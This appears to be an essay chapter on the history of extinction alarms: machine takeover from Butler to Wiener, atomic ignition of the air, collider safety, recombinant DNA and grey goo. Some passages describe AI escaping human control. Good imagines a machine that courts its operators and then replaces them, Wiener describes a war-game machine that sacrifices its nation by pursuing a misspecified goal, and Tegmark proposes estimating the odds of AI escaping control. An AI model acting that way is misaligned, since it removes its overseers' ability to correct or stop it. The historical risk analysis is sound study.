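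### Rule by machines, from Butler to Wiener

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, he wrote, and people were constantly giving them more power and more ability to regulate themselves. He concluded that humans would become the inferior race "in the course of ages".

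Butler expected humans to lose control to machines, but not to die out. He thought they would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably better off than before, because the machines would depend on people to feed and repair them and help them reproduce. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and said that if this was impossible, it proved our servitude had already begun. The letter also discusses courtship between steam engines, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant any of it.

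By the middle of the twentieth century, people who built or designed computers were saying similar things seriously. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In 1959 the mathematician I.J. Good argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and that the result would be either a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He later added that an off switch might not help, because a clever machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and eventually replace them with robots.

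The most careful of these early warnings came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. If that belief were true, people could always step in and correct the machine.

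His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple program gives fixed weights to features such as the number of pieces on each side, and picks the move with the highest total. This one also reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Its makers could in principle work out why it played as it did, but that might take much longer than the game.

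Wiener thought that speed was the main problem. To prevent a disaster, people must be able to stop a machine and also know that they should. If the machine acts faster than its owners can follow, they may learn that something is wrong only when it is too late.

Wiener also warned about giving machines the wrong goal. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. He also imagined a learning machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points. He concluded that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one "which we really desire".

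This danger differs from the one Haldane described because it arises when people use Wiener's machines for ordinary purposes. An atomic bomb can sit in a silo for decades and harms no one until somebody decides to use it. So governments' restraint from nuclear war gives only limited comfort about machines like Wiener's.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

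Samuel's reply is effective against the fear that machines will come to hate us, as Čapek's robots do. It is much less effective against Wiener's example of a bottle factory that has no will of its own and does exactly what its owner told it to. Wiener expected the trouble to come from what Samuel calls "subsidiary intentions", because a machine that correctly follows a badly chosen goal will arrive at steps that nobody wanted.

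### False alarms and untested warnings

In 1981 Samuel was asked to comment on one of Wiener's papers from 1952. In his draft, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation. He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

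Pessimists Archive takes the same view. Its article on Wiener says that his prophecies, like Butler's before them, failed to come true, and adds drily that "this time - like last time - it is different". Wiener had argued that his time was different because Butler's machines had only power, whereas those of 1960 could to some degree think and communicate. Harper also counts the machine fears of the 1920s, 1960s and 1980s among predictions that were "simply wrong".

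A reader commenting on the Pessimists Archive article replied that Wiener and his contemporaries underestimated how hard it would be to build a machine with general intelligence, and that nobody had come close to building one until now. If that is right, Butler's and Wiener's warnings are untested rather than false alarms. A warning is untested if it concerns a technology that nobody has built or an event that has not happened, so that events have neither confirmed nor refuted it.

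Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry. The engineer is wrong if one crosses safely, but if nothing heavier than a van has ever used the bridge, the warning is untested, even after years of safe crossings.

Wiener's warning was conditional. He wrote that "if the machines become more and more efficient" and work at a higher and higher psychological level, the rule of machines that Butler foresaw comes nearer. He gave no date, and he expected the brain to remain superior at some level "for a long time at least". The computers of 1981 did not come close to meeting his condition, so their safety record could not show whether he or Samuel was right. Samuel seems to have partly recognised this. In a fuller draft of his comments, he noted that new chips were closing the gap between the computer and the brain, and said he feared that Wiener would have been far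 more worried if he had foreseen them (Samuel, 1981).

The distinction applies to social-harm claims too. In an article drafted for the New York Times in 1949, Wiener predicted factories with almost no employees, and with them mass unemployment and an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". More than thirty years later, Samuel observed that the automatic factory was still not fully realised. So Wiener's prediction, which was about jobs rather than extinction, was also untested at that point.

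Pessimists Archive can fairly object that anyone can defend a failed prophecy by saying that its time has not yet come, and Butler's "in the course of ages" could protect his forever. But calling a warning untested gives its author no credit, because an untested warning should be counted as neither right nor wrong. A forecaster who gives a date loses this defense when the date passes. A long series of missed dates would be good evidence that such forecasters expect powerful machines too soon, but much weaker evidence about what the machines will do when they arrive.

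We can also check whether this time is different by comparing the machines with the condition in the warning. The steam engines of Butler's time could not learn, and Samuel's program could learn only one board game. The AI systems of 2026 write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on their own, so they come far closer to Wiener's condition than any machine he or Samuel saw. The decades in which nothing happened are therefore a poor guide to these systems.

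## Extinction alarms settled by physics

Some extinction claims are easier to check than Wiener's warning about machines. People feared that an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere alight and that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. In both cases, physicists had theories good enough to work out in advance whether this would happen.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley, California, to discuss the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, hoped to use its heat to set off a far larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked whether the bomb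 might ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into other nuclei and release energy. If that energy made more nitrogen react, the fire might spread around the world.

Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, called this "a terrible possibility" and told his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, since both are positively charged and repel each other. He found it "just incredibly unlikely", and he thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

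The best-known version of the calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses heat, and they applied the same test to air.

To work out the gain, they imagined a region of air so hot that nitrogen nuclei collided. Nobody had measured how often such collisions would cause a reaction, so they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that two nuclei reacted every time they touched, that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of energy used for nuclei), and that all of this energy stayed in the hot region.

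The energy is lost through electrons. Fast nuclei transfer energy to the electrons around them, and these electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the next layer.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller then compared the two rates at a range of temperatures. If the gain had ever caught up with the loss, air would have had an ignition temperature, above which the reaction could keep itself going, but it never did. They did call it "disquieting" that the ratio of loss to gain, which they named the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, to a minimum of only about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

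A safety factor of 1.6 means that for every unit of energy the reactions produced, the air would lose 1.6 units. It is a ratio of energies, so it doesn't give the probability of a disaster. If nitrogen had reacted more than 60 per cent faster than assumed, with everything else unchanged, the air would have gained more energy than it lost at that temperature.

The real margin was much wider, for three reasons. First, they assumed an unreasonably high reaction rate. Second, no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature, because the hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres to keep the reaction products inside it. By their figures, that would take more than a million kilograms of nuclear explosive, even if all of it split and all the energy went into the air, and they thought that at most 1 per cent would. Third, in a region that large, light would bounce off the hot electrons on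 its way out and carry away extra energy.

LA-602 dates from August 1946, 13 months after the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico, so the decision to go ahead can't have depended on it. Bethe said the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test because of his own work and Konopinski's. Teller was less emphatic. In October 1945 he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had required "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for making the earlier test look riskier. At Trinity, the flash lasted so long that James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

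LA-602 also ends less confidently than Bethe's account suggests. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allows for a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks a good experimental basis.

Later work made the conclusion firmer. Physicists trying to build a hydrogen bomb found that an atomic bomb could hardly ignite even deuterium, a much better fuel than air. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated what it would take for a nuclear explosion to spread through a planet's air or water. It could spread through the Earth's oceans only if they held 20 times as much deuterium as they do and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961,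 yielded about 50 megatons.

### Compton's odds

In a popular version of the story, the scientists accepted a small chance of destroying the world. The figure for that chance comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly* in 1959, after talking to Compton. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have proceeded if the chances had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) give Compton's limit as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck's wording supports three in a million, so the other figure is probably a copying error.

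Scientists may never have calculated the three-in-a-million figure. In 1975 a radiation physicist, Horace Dudley, repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. The magazine Nautilus raises another doubt about Buck's article, because many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. LA-602 compares energies and gives no odds. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how much risk the scientists were willing to take.

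### Strangelets and black holes

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces the alarm over the collider to a letter in *Scientific American* from a reader, Walter Wagner, who worried that RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but that the collider might conceivably make "strangelets". He thought a disaster implausible, but the press took up the new danger.

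Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark. If such matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might convert each nucleus it touched into more strange matter, growing until the whole Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across.

The laboratory asked Wilczek and three colleagues, including Jaffe and Busza, to assess the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found that a catastrophe would require four conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last for at least a while, the collider would have to be able to make one, and that lump would have to be negatively charged. Nuclei are positive, so they would repel a positive lump and it could not grow. The four physicists considered each condition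 unlikely.

Jaffe and his colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on the theory of strange matter. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. They estimated that iron nuclei had struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at energies matching those of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 200 billion collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. If collisions like these made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

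But when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, whatever they produce flies onward at great speed, and a strangelet moving that fast might break up before it could do any harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motion largely cancels out, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to stay in the Earth.

Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, tried to fix the argument by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space, sometimes nearly head-on, as particles do in RHIC. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into gas clouds that later form stars, and would make the stars explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, so the CERN team concluded that the risk from RHIC was less than two in a billion per year. The revised argument also has a gap. Strangelets that decayed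 after, say, a second would never reach a star, but one made at RHIC might still have time to start converting the Earth.

The CERN team wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". That phrase is misleading, because the upper limit on the risk was two in a billion per year, which adds up to one expected catastrophe over that period. With about 6 billion people alive, it also amounts to 12 expected deaths a year. The true risk could be far lower or zero, but a limit that high was hardly reassuring.

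In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent identified possible flaws in both teams' use of cosmic rays. He also noted that the Brookhaven reviewers had changed their position after criticism and accepted that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties would invalidate all the bounds from cosmic rays. However, Kent's criticism did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. His later paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that physicists generally found that case convincing. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argued in their own defence that a gap in the evidence from the Moon does not make a strangelet more likely.

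The alarm about black holes returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's much more powerful machine. Around 2001, physicists realised that if space had extra dimensions, the LHC might make microscopic black holes after all. In its 2003 safety study, CERN replied that they would evaporate at once by losing mass through Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, one of the leading experts on it, wrote with a colleague that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for them not to evaporate, but CERN still needed a safety argument that did not depend on evaporation.

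In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that any black holes the LHC made would last forever. If such black holes had an electric charge, cosmic rays must already have made many that stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both are still here. But a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would be so small and fast that it would pass straight through them. Their survival is therefore no evidence that a slow, neutral one from the LHC would be harmless.

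Giddings and Mangano then looked at how fast a trapped, neutral black hole would grow. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong at very short distances, and the growth rate depends on how far this extra strength reaches. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, the hole would need longer to consume the Earth than the solar system has left. If it reaches further, the hole could grow faster, but black holes made by cosmic rays would also grow quickly inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving ones. Those stars would have been destroyed long ago, yet astronomers have found some that are more than a billion years old. Their survival rules out any reach above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments together cover every possible reach.

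The answer applies only to a particular range of energies. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) reassessed the dangers because physicists had proposed a collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official assessment, also concluded that the collisions posed no danger. All five members of the group that wrote it worked at CERN, and John Ellis told staff there that he wanted to give them "the ammunition" to convince others, so they were hardly neutral. But they and Giddings and Mangano published their reasoning, so rivals could look for mistakes in it, whereas nobody could check Fredric Wertham's case notes on comic books.

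Ellis also said that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working. Johnson points out that switching it on would have proved little, because a black hole might grow unnoticed for years. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who opposed the project, calculated that the world might end just over five years after the first full-energy collisions. The LHC has run at close to full energy since 2015, so that date has passed. But for one arrangement of extra dimensions, Giddings and Mangano calculated that a black hole would take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth, so the reassurance in that case rests entirely on evidence from stars.

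Opponents also went to court, but by the end of 2009 no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe. Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii, arguing that the US government had helped pay for the LHC and so owed the public an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 because the American role was too small to give her jurisdiction, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". A Swiss court dismissed another case because CERN has immunity under a treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights refused in a short email to halt the project, without giving reasons. A German case was before the Federal Constitutional Court in early 2009.

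### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ (one in ten thousand trillion trillion trillion) for a black hole disaster. It is hard to believe that anyone could be so sure of not having made a mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this doubt into a formula. They argue that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they really give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

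P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we put the chance that it is flawed at only one in 1,000. Disaster is unlikely even if the report is flawed, so we put the chance of disaster in that case at one in 1,000 too. The first half of the formula is almost exactly one in a billion. The second half is 1/1,000 times 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed. If the report had given Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the total would still be about one in a million.

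A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also counted about 30 steps in the CERN team's argument about RHIC. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, far above its result of two in a billion. The argument did contain a flaw, because it overlooked that no one would survive the planet's destruction to observe it. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005. Their corrected limit, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original.

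A more alarming example is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in March 1954. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. They thought that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would play no part, but it produced a great deal of extra fuel for the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers were among the best physicists in the world, knew the stakes were high, and had a good theory, but they left a reaction out of their model.

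Castle Bravo was 2.5 times as powerful as expected, an error larger than the 1.6 safety factor in LA-602. Nielsen says he is glad that physicists got the lithium wrong and the nitrogen right. The nitrogen calculation was less fragile, though. The bomb's designers gave their best estimate, so a surprise could push the yield up or down. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately chose assumptions that made ignition look easier than it was, so many of their possible errors would have meant that the air was even safer than they calculated. But exaggerating the reactions they included could not protect against one they had overlooked, which is the kind of mistake that Castle Bravo exposed.

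The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A). Ord and his colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it, and their one in 1,000 is only an illustration. A faulty proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge likely to fall, and most of the flaws in the collider arguments turned out to be harmless. Having several independent arguments helps, which is why Giddings and Mangano's case is strong. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, physicists would have to be wrong about evaporation, electric charge and white dwarfs all at once.

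The formula matters most when somebody claims that a risk is tiny, as Andrew Ng does in putting the risk of extinction by AI at one in 10 million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that his reasoning is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of extinction if it is, the risk is about one in 10,000, a thousand times his figure. The same correction makes hardly any difference to a high estimate such as Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent, and a mistake in his reasoning could just as easily mean the true risk is lower.

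### A Compton constant for AI

The alarms about the atmosphere and the colliders were claims about human extinction, and both now appear to have been false. Physicists could answer them because they already had well-tested theories of nuclei, radiation and gravity, and because the questions were narrow ones about whether a reaction in nitrogen would spread or a black hole would grow. The answers were also available before the experiments took place. Physics could not settle whether people would use the bombs against each other, and Teller told Fermi that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour.

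In 2025 Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, proposed with three of his students that AI companies attempt a similar calculation. The companies would work out a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian. "They have to calculate the percentage." He said he had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

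The name is slightly unfortunate, since Compton may never have calculated any such probability. A more serious problem is that AI researchers have nothing like the theory Bethe used. He could work out how strongly two nitrogen nuclei repel each other, but nobody can yet calculate from an AI system's training what goals it will pursue, or whether people could still stop it once it was much more capable than they are. A percentage for AI risk therefore depends heavily on judgement, even when somebody reaches it by multiplying numbers.

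*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers this objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that risk estimates are often imprecise and disputed, and that people who have to decide must use the best expert judgement they can get. This is a good reason to take rough estimates seriously in making decisions, but it does not show that a rough estimate can end a disagreement as Bethe's calculation did.

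Nielsen, who finds the danger from AI plausible, says that well-informed people disagree about it intensely and that their intuitions depend heavily on their backgrounds. Teller and Bethe disagreed too, but Teller seems to have changed his mind quickly once he saw the calculation. Neither Ng nor Hubinger has a calculation that would make the other concede. Someone who dismisses the AI warning because the atmosphere did not catch fire is relying on a proof like Bethe's, which Ng does not have.

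## Extinction alarms met by restraint or still open

Biologists who worried about gene splicing in the 1970s had no calculation like Bethe's to reassure them, so they postponed some of their own experiments. Calculation alone also couldn't settle later alarms about self-replicating machines, nuclear winter and mirror-image bacteria, because the processes involved were too complicated.

### Recombinant DNA

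Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His laboratory planned to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because one of the agents in use might turn out to cause cancer in people. Berg dropped that part of the plan. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), his student Janet Mertz said she didn't want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". A million deaths would have been about one in 4,000 of the people then alive, far short of extinction.

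By 1973 two other Californian scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had made the technique much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, especially cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The scientists feared that what these experiments produced might spread through human, animal and plant populations and "possibly increase the incidence of cancer or other diseases". They said they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they did not mention extinction.

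Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to *The Asilomar Conference*, a study by Grace (2015) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. They still ruled out the most worrying experiments, and for some others they required strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against the organisers' document, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

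In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines. Time's 1977 article *DOOMSDAY* describes four levels of containment, from P-1, which required ordinary laboratory precautions, to P-4, which required a sealed building with airlocks, showers for the workers and cabinets accessible only through attached gloves.

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new genetics laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had warned of "a creation that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". The city asked for a three-month halt, which it later extended by three months, and appointed a review board of local residents. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 the board unanimously decided that the research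 could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

Opponents made more dramatic claims than the 1974 letter did, but most of these also fell well short of predicting extinction. One residents' committee argued that an accident with DNA could be worse than a nuclear explosion because the end would be "lingering and painful", but it was referring to the residents of Cambridge. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard and the best-known scientific critic, objected to handing over three billion years of evolution to scientists who were "eager to play around" with it. But in *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, Wald (1976) asked only that the work move to a few national or regional laboratories, with steady monitoring of the staff. He cited 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years at the Fort Detrick virus laboratories, despite very careful containment. These figures are good evidence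 that germs infect laboratory workers, but not that the infections would spread worldwide.

Liebe Cavalieri, a biochemist at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, came closest to warning of extinction. In *New strains of life—or death*, Cavalieri (1976) wrote that a single unnoticed accident "could contaminate the entire earth" with an agent that nobody could eradicate. He noted that people had called atomic bombs and nerve gas threats to human existence, and he considered a new form of life more worrying because nobody could call it back. But the outcomes he said might follow were epidemics, and he wrote of a disease "attacking millions" rather than everyone. In his main example, a technician pours bacteria carrying cancer genes down a sink. The genes pass to ordinary *E. coli* in the sewage, shellfish pick up the bacteria, and people who eat the shellfish spread the bacteria to others.

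Dire warnings about humanity can also be about something other than extinction. In 1985 Rainer Flöhl, science editor of a leading West German newspaper, wrote that genetic engineering threatened the "essence of the human being" as never before. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) connects such statements with fears of cloning and eugenics. People in that debate worried that scientists would redesign human beings. Recombinant DNA is therefore at most a borderline case of an extinction alarm.

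Cavalieri's scenario depended on altered bacteria surviving in competition with ordinary ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* gives the main objection, which is that strains of *E. coli* compete intensely in the gut and most new ones die out within days. According to Time, defenders of the research also pointed out that five years of work had produced no reported infection. This was less convincing, since cancers can take much longer than that to appear.

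A more useful, direct test was reported in 1979 by a team that included Mark Israel, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The test covered only one virus and one weakened bacterial strain, but it examined the step that had worried Pollack.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines as such evidence accumulated. Grace reports that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research, but the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the NIH had tightened some rules while loosening others. They judge that the fears of "Frankenstein-type microbes" were greatly overstated.

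The warning about accidents in ordinary gene splicing was mostly a false alarm rather than a case of averted harm. If the strict rules had been preventing epidemics, relaxing them should have let some through, but none followed. The scientists who gave the warning still had good reason to check before going ahead. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the start, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was "overblown and under blown at the same time", because people thought about accidental leaks and ignored bioterrorism.

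### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom and could also copy themselves. He imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to make a copy. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw materials long before.

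Most of the book is about the benefits of such machines, but Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous ones could outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People interested in nanotechnology called this the grey goo problem. Unlike most of the claims about recombinant DNA, Drexler's warning explained how humans could go extinct, since the machines would destroy the biosphere we need to live.

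Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He worried about genetic engineering and robots as well as nanotechnology, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He argued that one self-copying machine can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research.

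The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could never work, because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who thought assemblers possible, calculated in 2000 how quickly they could consume the biosphere. Chemical reactions release heat, so machines that reproduced fast would be easy to detect. Replicators that warmed the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months, which would leave time to respond. His calculation makes grey goo less frightening, but it doesn't rule it out, whereas physicists did rule out setting the atmosphere on fire.

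In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and they advised regulators to focus on more immediate questions, such as whether tiny manufactured particles were toxic.

Drexler changed his position that year in *Safe exponential manufacturing*, a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Phoenix and Drexler argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves. It could sit on a desk with its parts fixed in place and depend on special supplies of chemicals. They argued that a machine able to run on what it found in the natural environment would be far harder to design and would serve no industrial purpose, so nobody would make one by accident.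 They did not rule out such a machine, but they were more worried about people using molecular manufacturing to make weapons.

The 2004 paper removed the laboratory accident, the most famous part of the alarm, but left deliberate misuse as a concern. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so the warning remains untested. A low probability is reasonable, because the warning's originator now considers the accident unlikely and many chemists doubt that the machines could exist.

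### Yudkowsky's forecast

Critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky sometimes cite a prediction about nanotechnology against his warnings about AI. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) reports that he "once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity 'no later than 2010'".

The wording is slightly wrong. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes at length the original passage, which comes from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999. In it, Yudkowsky says that Drexler expects nanotechnology in about 2013, and then adds, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". He was predicting when the technology would arrive, not when humanity would end.

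But the Guardian's version is close to what he believed. The same passage calls deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty". Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. If nobody intervened, he expected its development to lead quickly to war and leave the world "destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". He thought such a war far more likely than grey goo, but he was less sure that it would kill everyone, and wrote only of a "significant probability" of human extinction. His remedy was to build an artificial intelligence smarter than people before nanotechnology arrived, by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

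He was clearly wrong about the date. He first gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and later moved his estimate earlier. His prediction of what people would do with it is untested.

Garfinkel, who thinks the danger from AI deserves very serious attention, treats the episode as a sign that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. He admits that he deliberately chose poor predictions and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 at the time. Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The failed date is still a reason to discount his certainty about AI, especially about timing. It doesn't affect the estimates of people who never shared his view of nanotechnology. The Guardian's reviewer also points out that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

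### Nuclear winter

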